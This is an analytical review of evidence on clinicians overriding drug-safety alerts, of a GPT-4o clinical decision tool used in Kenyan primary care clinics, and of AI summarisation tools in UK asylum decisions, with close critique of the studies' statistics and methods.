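The differences between types of alert were even larger. In the teaching hospital, reviewers agreed with 98% of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of those of allergy alerts, but with only 2.2% when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. In the intensive care units, at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, staff overrode 97% of kidney alerts and reviewers mostly approved, because about half of the overrides they examined concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The hospital's previous, home-built system had not shown those alerts.

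The two Boston reviewers, both pharmacists, agreed in 92% of cases. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. They therefore applied the criteria consistently, but both could have missed something the doctor knew and never wrote down.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 68.2% of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care were appropriate. The sample consisted of eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, so the result may not hold for other providers. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 put the patient at risk of low blood pressure or a sharp fall in it.

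Reviewers in the Boston audit also looked for harm. Patients received the drug after 1,636 overrides, and the reviewers, who did not know which overrides were appropriate, identified 56 possible or definite injuries. The rate was 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Later papers, including the one by Masud and colleagues, cite this as a sixfold increase in risk.

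Only four of the 56 injuries were definite, and 36 were a lengthening of the QT interval, a change on a heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. The reviewers considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging whether an override was appropriate. Patients who started with a long interval were presumably more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an injury, so part of the sixfold difference in injury rates may reflect differences between patients that existed before the prescription. The two rates also imply that only about 13 of the injuries followed inappropriate overrides. The other 43 or so followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate, perhaps because the patient needed the drug despite the risk.

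### Why a careless doctor can pass the audit

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drug-safety alerts matter. A doctor who reads them all and overrides only the 900 that don't matter has the same 90% override rate as a doctor who overrides 900 without reading any.

| | Override rate | Appropriate share of overrides | Important alerts overridden | Accepted alerts that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful doctor | 90% | 100% | 0 | 100 of 100 |
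| Careless doctor | 90% | 90% | 90 | 10 of 100 |

The careless doctor would look good in either stage of the audit because the share of appropriate overrides depends heavily on how many alerts are worth heeding. The last column shows why auditors also need to review accepted alerts to measure judgement.

Doctors in the Alabama records overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts. In 70% of all the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before. In 52%, they had received it after staff recorded the allergy, and many of those overrides were probably sensible. In the other 18%, the earlier dose may have caused the reaction. But doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had already had and 98.8% of the others. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5%. These rates should have differed more if doctors had been checking each patient's history.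 Masud and colleagues accept that overriding may have become a habit.

Doctors do distinguish between some alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a narrow alert for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had a record of taking this type of painkiller and 4%, calculated from the same counts, when there was no such record. The doctors were evidently responding to something about the case, though earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

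Sometimes the problem is the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines, but fired when a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Other alerts are irrelevant to safety. In a hospital survey, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), the most disliked alert was a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time.

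Override rates also depend on how hard an alert is to override. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a hospital's software intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so ease of dismissal does not explain the whole gap. Override rates from different hospitals still can't be fairly compared without knowing which alerts each one lets its doctors ignore.

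The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts are a poor guide to which explanation applies. In Alabama the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%. Only 0.4% of the reasons were that the allergy record was wrong. Doctors told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In the Boston units, where only allergy alerts required a reason, doctors gave one for 28% of the interaction alerts they overrode, usually "Will monitor".

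Auditors can check some of the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 59.6% of the time. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, so an auditor could look for a second reading. The Boston researchers suggest having the software order the relevant blood test when a doctor chooses "Will monitor".

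### Too many alerts or too little time

In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), alert fatigue means that alerts have taken so much time and mental energy that people override the relevant ones along with the rest. Lack of time is a separate problem, since a doctor with a full waiting room may dismiss even the only alert of the day. Removing alerts would help that doctor less than it would help one who has a free afternoon but dismisses the fiftieth alert.

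Ancker and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes using records from 2010 to 2013. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats.

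The evidence comes mainly from the reminders, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts and the rate could hardly fall further. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which does not fit well with the idea of overload. The researchers suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, explains this result.

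Ancker and colleagues found no link between acceptance of alerts and workload, which they measured by the number of patients and visits per year. This does not rule out an effect of time pressure, because a doctor with more visits per year may still have more time for each patient. A doctor who sees 24 patients one day a week has about 1,200 visits a year, while one who sees 12 patients a day, four days a week, has about 2,400. The second doctor has twice the annual workload but twice as long for each patient. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data on time pressure.

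Researchers also looked for desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the longer they have had it. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had a high response that then fell, probably because patients who came later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. By contrast, *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of a whole hospital, found that overrides increased, especially among doctors who received the most alerts. Those doctors may have grown tired of the alerts or had more chances to learn which ones were useless.

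There is little evidence broken down by shift or patient load. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* counted alerts from infusion pumps and found that a larger share came during the evening shift. The chance that starting an infusion would trigger an alert did not differ significantly between shifts, so the evening staff apparently saw more alerts because they started more infusions. Alert counts cannot show whether they also read each alert less carefully.

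In the Seoul emergency department, doctors overrode 57.1% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 68.6% for the least urgent. One might expect the opposite pattern if haste were the main cause of overrides, but doctors may take more care when a mistake could be fatal, and a patient's urgency doesn't measure how crowded the department is. Residents overrode 64.2% of alerts and senior doctors 55.9%, even though experienced doctors supposedly need the alerts less.

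Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described time pressure, bad timing and irrelevance as different sources of fatigue. Some reported less fatigue from alerts of little use, and one said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue". A system that everyone ignores could therefore get the best score on a survey that measures only fatigue.

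### What happens when hospitals remove alerts

Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. This sounds as if the pharmacists began to pay more attention, but the same fall could occur without any change in their behaviour. If staff override $O$ of $N$ alerts, and the hospital removes $R$ alerts that they always overrode, the new rate is

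$$\frac{O - R}{N - R}$$

Suppose clinicians override 930 of 1,000 alerts. If a filter removes 500 alerts that they would have overridden, the override rate falls from 93% to 86% (430 of 500), but clinicians still accept only 70 alerts. To learn whether filtering helps, researchers have to follow the remaining alerts, or the prescriptions and patients they are meant to protect.

A stepped-wedge trial in nine Dutch intensive care units tested drug-combination alerts tailored to intensive care. A panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which combinations were dangerous enough there to justify an alert, and the software stopped showing alerts for the others. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 9,887 patients. High-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000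 drug administrations, a drop of 26% before adjustment and 12% after it (95% interval 5% to 18%).

This is good evidence that the filtered system made prescribing safer, but it is less clear that removing alerts was the reason. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from none to a short list, so for them the trial tested adding alerts. If the units were of equal size, a 27% fall in those four and no change in the other five would also average out to a 12% fall. The plan also included training in every unit and reports comparing each unit's prescribing with that of the others. Separate results for the five units that already had alerts would show whether doctors there heeded the remaining alerts more.

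Patients may have benefited as well. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review in German, reports that intensive care stays became shorter and that staff monitored more of the high-risk combinations properly. Shorter stays are only indirect evidence of less harm from drugs, because many other factors affect when a patient can leave.

Few studies of prescribing alerts measure patient outcomes. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 found better prescribing. These included 50 of the 56 before-and-after and time-series studies but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, so the weaker designs may have overstated the benefit. Eleven studies reported on pat outcomes (the abstract gives 10), and seven of those found a benefit. One trial ended early because an alert that was almost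 impossible to override delayed treatment for some patients who needed an antibiotic and led doctors to stop a blood thinner by mistake for others.

### Override rates for newer AI aids

Much less is known about overrides of aids that use machine learning. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies and found four that reported override rates, which ranged from 12% to 38%. Another passage in the paper gives the number of such studies as one. Either way, few studies reported override rates, partly because 76% ran the aid on past records, where no clinician was present to override it.

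The override rates of 12% to 38% for predictive aids can't fairly be compared with the 98.9% for allergy alerts in Alabama. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe, while a predictive aid may give advice before the clinician decides. The few teams that publish an override rate for predictive aids may also be those whose aids clinicians liked.

A low override rate is not necessarily good either. The aids' average accuracy was 76.5% across the studies that measured it. If an aid with that accuracy gave yes-or-no advice and clinicians overrode it in 12% of cases, they would follow wrong advice in at least 11 of every 100 cases.

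## A language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenyan clinics

Unlike drug-safety software, a language model can read everything a clinician has typed about a visit and comment on any part of it. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has offered its staff such a tool, AI Consult, since 2024. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship and usually works without a doctor.

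In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. The advice led to no change in the notes in 62% of the 1,469 visits that a panel of physicians reviewed. In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks every visit automatically.

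### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the new version works. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, a summary of clinical guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green produces a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious problems such as missing vital signs, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, though they can still leave the plan unchanged.

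Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check earlier. Penda also made the model more lenient about gaps in a patient's history, to avoid alert fatigue.

### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compares 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. They treated the first month as a settling-in period and based their main results on March and April.

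OpenAI chose 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the notes of 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The researchers also had language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rate the notes.

| Reduction in errors with the tool | Physicians' ratings, first month | Physicians' ratings, March–April | GPT-4.1's ratings, March–April |
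|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% | 47% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 19% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 22% |

These are relative reductions. They imply that, by the physicians' ratings, the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one.

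Patients in the group with the tool were not clearly more likely to say they had improved. When Penda telephoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they had not improved, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect guide to the quality of care. They were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

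### Warnings left in red

To track how often clinicians acted on the tool's ratings, Penda's managers used the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last rating in any category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the model checks the notes again and the rating usually turns yellow or green.

Unlike an ordinary override rate, this measure has a comparison group. The model also rated the notes of clinicians without the tool, but they did not see the ratings. Between 45% and 50% of these clinicians' visits started with a red rating, and about 40% ended with one. Some red ratings therefore cleared without anyone seeing them, presumably because clinicians later filled in the missing details. Someone looking only at logs from the group with the tool would have credited the tool with similar corrections.

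At first the rate was 35 to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were changing very little. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues, discussed real cases at training sessions, and told clinicians how their rates compared with others'. It also asked them to type their notes during the visit, since some had been typing them after the patient had collected the medicines. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

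Korom and colleagues conclude that this work was as necessary as a capable model, and they point out that errors fell more after the first month. That evidence is suggestive at best, because Penda also rewrote the model's instructions and fixed slow responses during the first month, when red warnings did not appear reliably. Clinicians also had more practice by March. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% to 13%, but both figures are uncertain enough that chance could explain the change. Penda could have isolated the effect of coaching by randomly choosing which clinicians received it first.

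The left-in-red rate is related to the quality of treatment decisions. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the treatment rating ended red, 54% where it ended yellow and 34% where it ended green. For the choice of tests, the colours were unrelated to errors. Physicians found no error in about a third of the treatments left in red, so a manager who demanded a rate of zero would be asking clinicians to change some sound decisions. If managers rank clinicians on the rate, clinicians might also learn which phrases avoid a red rating.

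### A trial that followed patients

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' health began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or died.

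Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

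Adjustment was reasonable because the share of patients in each group varied widely between clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another had 90 and 585. If failure was more common in the clinics where most patients saw a clinician with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. As in the Saudi sepsis trial, though, any sign of benefit depends on the adjustment.

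The trial was large enough to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, but expecting a drop that large was optimistic. If every failure came from a treatment error, and failures fell by the same 13% as rated errors had, the rate would drop only from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that would take roughly 134,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000.

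Penda records around 400,000 visits a year. If patients qualified and consented at the same rates as in the first study, Penda could enrol that many in about nine months, though telephoning them all would be expensive. It may also be unwilling to withhold the tool for that long. Korom told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

A 14-day follow-up can also miss benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a baby who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about the heart rate led Njeri to listen to the baby's chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If Njeri had missed the defect, the cold might still have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would then have counted as a success.

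Clinicians in the trial often did not follow good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the physicians considered the clinicians' responses unjustified in 72% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, so their trial may show its effect without the intensive coaching of the earlier rollout.

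### Better care or better notes

The error ratings are based on clinicians' notes. A clinician may ask whether a child has been vomiting but type the answer only because the tool prompts for it. The patient gets the same care, but the rater sees a more complete history. By the end of the first study, notes were about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, where missing text matters most. GPT-4.1's ratings also showed a larger improvement than the physicians' ratings in three of the four categories. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the clinicians were already writing for a language model.

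In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied the problem directly in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using either plan, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

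The two kinds of rater disagreed about how much the revisions reduced errors. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians who read only the records found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by 16 percentage points. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw a fall of less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Across all 450 patients in the main comparison, the fall was 1 point. Detection of malaria, urinary infections and anaemia, checked against test results, also showed no improvement. Yet the health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases.

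The academic physicians may have been right about some patients, because they gave more credit for treating high blood pressure, whose benefits can take years to appear. The Nigerian workers also had different training from Penda's clinicians, and their plans had no effect on treatment. The study shows that reviewers of notes can see a large improvement where physicians who know the patients see almost none, but for these reasons it doesn't show that Penda's improvements existed only in the notes.

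The Kenyan trial does not settle whether the tool changes outcomes for patients. Clinicians with the tool had 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their treatment plan. But the researchers found no difference in antibiotic use among patients with fever, in malaria prescribing or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which indicates a difference in the medicines patients received. The tool cost 4 cents per patient to run.

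### Who ran the studies, and who had already used the tool

OpenAI paid for the first study, and its employees helped analyse and write it. The later trial received money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but took no part in the research. Two of the trial's researchers hold stock options in Penda. The trial's Kenyan physicians also preferred the notes written with the tool, so OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to explain that preference.

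Safety findings can still depend on who reviews the advice. Penda's own staff audited 100 uses of the first version and found no unsafe advice. The panel in the safety study by Agweyu and colleagues judged 7.8% of that version's responses harmful, or about eight in every 100. Of the 115 responses judged harmful, 67 at least partly influenced the final notes, though follow-up found no injuries. The model's advice reduced an existing risk in 118 visits.

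Clinicians also learn from the tool. In the first study, the share of visits that started with a red rating fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the group without it. This learning is part of the tool's benefit, but if it spreads to the comparison group, the measured difference shrinks. One clinician described a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the tool. The later trial was more exposed to this problem. Some clinicians in its comparison group had also taken part in the first study, and about half of them had just used the tool for eleven weeks, if the trial's random assignment ignored the earlier one.

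### Longer visits and busy clinics

In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The gap was larger in visits where the tool ran more often, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to it. If these figures measure continuous work, a clinician would see 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6. Njeri says that Penda's staff may see five or six an hour, so patients might have to wait longer. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians may have become quicker with practice, or they may have given the warnings less attention.

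Neither study compares busy clinics with quiet ones in its main results. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in the tool's effect between day and night or between weekdays and weekends. But only 356 patients came at night and 561 at weekends, so there were probably about 7 treatment failures at night and 12 at weekends to analyse. The time of day is also a poor measure of workload, since a clinic may have fewer staff at night. Penda could measure workload by the number of patients waiting per clinician on duty, and compare the two groups of clinicians at the same clinic in the same hour.

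### Newer models and other trials

GPT-4o was already not OpenAI's best medical model when the first study appeared. OpenAI reported that a later model, o3, scored twice as high on its health benchmark, and GPT-4o is now several generations old. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because advice is little use after the clinician has decided. A better model might catch some of the treatment errors in visits that GPT-4o rated green, but it would not necessarily make clinicians act on warnings that were already sound.

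Few other studies have followed patients. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of various AI aids and found limited and inconsistent effects on patients. None of the studies reported how often clinicians overrode the aid. The only trial of a language model in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, used standardised cases instead of real patients. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%.

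Getting clinicians to keep using such aids may be difficult. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* reports that use fell steadily during a four-week pilot in a hospital emergency department. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned trial of ChatGPT-5 in intensive care. According to its registry details on Syfrah, it aims to enroll 1,000 patients, with medical errors as the main outcome and deaths within 90 days as a secondary one. Deaths are far more common in intensive care than in Penda's clinics, but 1,000 patients would still be too few to detect a modest reduction in deaths.

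## AI summaries in UK asylum decisions

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, gives its asylum caseworkers two tools that write some of what they read before deciding, whereas Penda's tool comments on what a clinician has already typed. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

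Neither tool recommends granting or refusing asylum, so caseworkers have nothing to override. A summary can still change a decision by leaving something out. The caseworker has to decide whether the applicant really fears persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion, and then whether persecution is reasonably likely if the applicant returns. If the summary omits an arrest, the claim looks weaker. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) cites research showing that language models can neglect the middle of a long text and miss what a speaker only implies.

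### A shrinking queue and inexperienced staff

The Home Office began testing the tools while it was trying to clear a large backlog. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the number of cases awaiting a first decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025, and dropped below the target of 50,000 the following month. Tuckett, who heads the independent inspectorate for borders and immigration, concludes that making this progress harmed the quality of decisions and the staff.

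In the inspectors' survey, 84% of 252 caseworkers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said managers prioritised its quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual turnover of 42%. Those who left had typically done the job for about 11 months. The Home Office replied that turnover had been higher in 2021.

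Staff turnover matters for the tools because new caseworkers are less likely to notice when a summary leaves something out. In Allegheny County, many screeners had learned to read the family records before the scoring tool existed, which may have kept them from being misled when its scores were wrong.

The pressure also made the interviews worse. Managers expected caseworkers to finish them in two hours, although the Home Office says caseworkers have been able to take up to three since November 2024. Inspectors found cases in which caseworkers asked applicants to keep their answers short and left important facts unexplored. Even a perfect summary of such an interview can lack information the caseworker needs.

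### Disagreement about how good the decisions were

Home Office reviewers score a sample of decisions from 1 to 5 in a system called Calibre. Scores of 1 and 2 are satisfactory. A 3 means a significant error, a 4 means a critical error but probably the right outcome, and a 5 usually means the outcome is probably wrong.

The target is for 75% of decisions to be satisfactory. Inspectors calculated that in the year to October 2025, 54% were satisfactory, 40% had serious faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% fell into the lowest category. The Home Office's own figure for satisfactory decisions in the same period was 62%, which the inspectors could not reconcile with theirs. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a description of the UK asylum system, cites a National Audit Office finding that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had significant or critical errors.

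The result also depends on who reviews the decisions. In August and September 2025, the Home Office's chief casework team examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged that 37 (79%) rested on too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett calls this a limited exercise, and the cases may not have been typical, but the rate is much higher than the 6% figure.

The measure may soon change as well. The Home Office has proposed describing decisions that score 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors". If it then published only the share of correct decisions, the figure would rise from 54% to 94% without any decision getting better, and nobody could use it to compare quality before and after the AI tools arrived. In February 2026 the responsible minister told Parliament that the department had delayed its 2024/25 quality figures while it reviewed how to present them (Norris,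 2026, *Asylum*).

### What inspectors found about AI

Tuckett's report devotes one paragraph to AI. All units had the policy search tool by July 2025, but inspectors found that its effectiveness and reliability varied, and they give no error rate. Managers blamed low awareness of the tool on Copilot launching at the same time. Copilot is a Microsoft assistant that staff are not allowed to use in asylum interviews or decisions.

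In the survey, which closed on August 7, 2025, 38% of caseworkers had used the policy search tool and 56% had used no AI at all. Of the 138 who gave a view on accuracy, 52% agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, and 15% disagreed. Of the 137 who gave a view on productivity, 40% thought the tools had made them more productive and 28% thought they had not. These answers cover any AI tool a caseworker had used, so they are only a rough guide to opinions of the official tool.

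In the survey, 15% of caseworkers said they had used AI other than the two Home Office tools in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence of inappropriate use of Copilot and ChatGPT in both, which managers said they had dealt with. The use of other AI makes the official tools harder to evaluate, because a comparison group without them may still be using AI.

It also makes mistakes harder to trace. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a Moroccan woman and her child. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) notes that WIRED did not report whether either official tool was involved.

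### Where the hour per case comes from

The Home Office tested the summarisation tool in two decision-making units, for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and eight more in September and October. It chose these units because they were available. In the first round, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. From October to December, the Home Office tested the policy search tool in two other units, where 50 caseworkers used it and 30 did not. Its evaluation does not describe how caseworkers were divided between the groups. If managers picked quick or enthusiastic people to try the tools, the comparison would overstate how much the tools sped up the work.

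Caseworkers logged their own times. Those with summaries took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Those with the policy search tool spent 37 minutes less per case on research, about 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The government adds the two figures to claim a saving of around an hour per case. But the pilots took place in different units, so nobody measured the saving for a caseworker with both tools. The Home Office also published no margin of error for either figure.

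People who know they are testing a time-saving tool may underreport how long their work took. The number of cases they logged is a crude check on this. In the summarisation pilot, both groups logged about 3.2 cases per person in each eight-week round. In the policy search pilot, caseworkers with the tool logged 5.4 cases each, compared with 7.1 for those without it. The tool did not necessarily slow anyone down, because some people may have forgotten to log cases or had other work to do. But the counts are not evidence that the time saved led to more finished cases.

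In the pilot, specialists checked each summary for accuracy before caseworkers could use it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete and sent those cases through the normal process. The reported saving of 23 minutes per case apparently leaves out the specialists' time. Checking a summary against a 50-page transcript could easily take longer than that, in which case the pilot would have used more staff time than it saved.

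Removing the cases with faulty summaries may also have left the test group with easier ones. Suppose the faulty summaries came from long interviews that take 120 minutes to review, while the others take 67. A group that kept all its cases would average 72 minutes, so the test group, at 67, would appear 5 minutes faster even if the summaries saved no time.

### What the quality check could have detected

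To compare quality, the Home Office used Calibre to review a sample of decisions from each group. It found that reviewers had "sustained" a similar proportion in both groups and concluded that neither tool had affected quality. It did not publish the proportions or the sample sizes. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a June decision by the UK's information regulator (the ICO), upheld the department's refusal to release requested information about the pilot evaluation.

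The summarisation pilot was too small to support that conclusion even if reviewers had checked every logged case. There were 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The smallest difference that such a comparison would detect four times out of five is roughly

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of decisions in the two groups and $p$ is the usual share of satisfactory ones. The 2.8 combines the standard 5% threshold for statistical significance with an 80% chance of detection. If we take the inspectors' 54% as an illustration, $\delta$ is about 16 percentage points.

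| | Decisions with the tool | Decisions without it | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, if reviewers checked every logged case | 334 | 95 | 16 points |
| Policy search, if reviewers checked every logged case | 270 | 214 | 13 points |
| Either tool, if reviewers checked 50 in each group | 50 | 50 | 28 points |

The real thresholds are probably higher, because the same caseworker made several of the decisions and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

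If summaries had lowered the share of satisfactory decisions from 54% to 49%, a full review of the pilot would have had only about a one in seven chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take about 1,560 decisions in each group. Together, the two groups would include roughly as many decisions as the Home Office's routine reviews of these units cover in a year.

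"Sustained" may also be a lower standard than "satisfactory". If reviewers sustained every decision whose outcome was probably right, they would have sustained about 94% of decisions, based on the inspectors' figures. The pilot could then have reliably detected a rise in wrong outcomes only if the rate went from 6% to about 15%.

The Home Office seems to have compared reviewers' assessments of the two groups' decisions, which is what Calibre records. The lawyers whom Open Rights Group consulted seem to have misread this as a comparison only of how often the groups reached the same outcome. But they also argue that a proper test would measure whether the tools identified or missed the relevant facts, and the Home Office published no such measure for the decisions in its pilot.

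Removing the faulty 9% is a bigger problem for the quality finding than for the time savings. The main danger is that a caseworker will accept a wrong or incomplete summary, and specialists had removed those most likely to cause this. In Allegheny County, the faulty scores reached staff, so researchers could study what happened next. The Home Office's pilot could show only how caseworkers manage with summaries that a specialist has approved. Since the rollout, caseworkers have received summaries without specialist screening.

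The Home Office also asked 11 caseworkers about the summaries after the second round. None thought a summary had influenced their decisions, but they could not have reported the effect of a missing fact they never noticed. In a survey after the first round, 42% said the summaries gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing that calls for suspending both tools, cites the 23% as a share of caseworkers. Only 26 people answered the survey, so 23% is about six people.

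### One in five summaries failed a check

The Home Office's evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring them closely afterwards. The department gave all caseworkers the policy search tool in July 2025 and the summarisation tool on April 27, 2026. An MP had asked about error rates earlier that April, and Norris replied with the figures from the 2024 pilot a week before the summarisation tool launched.

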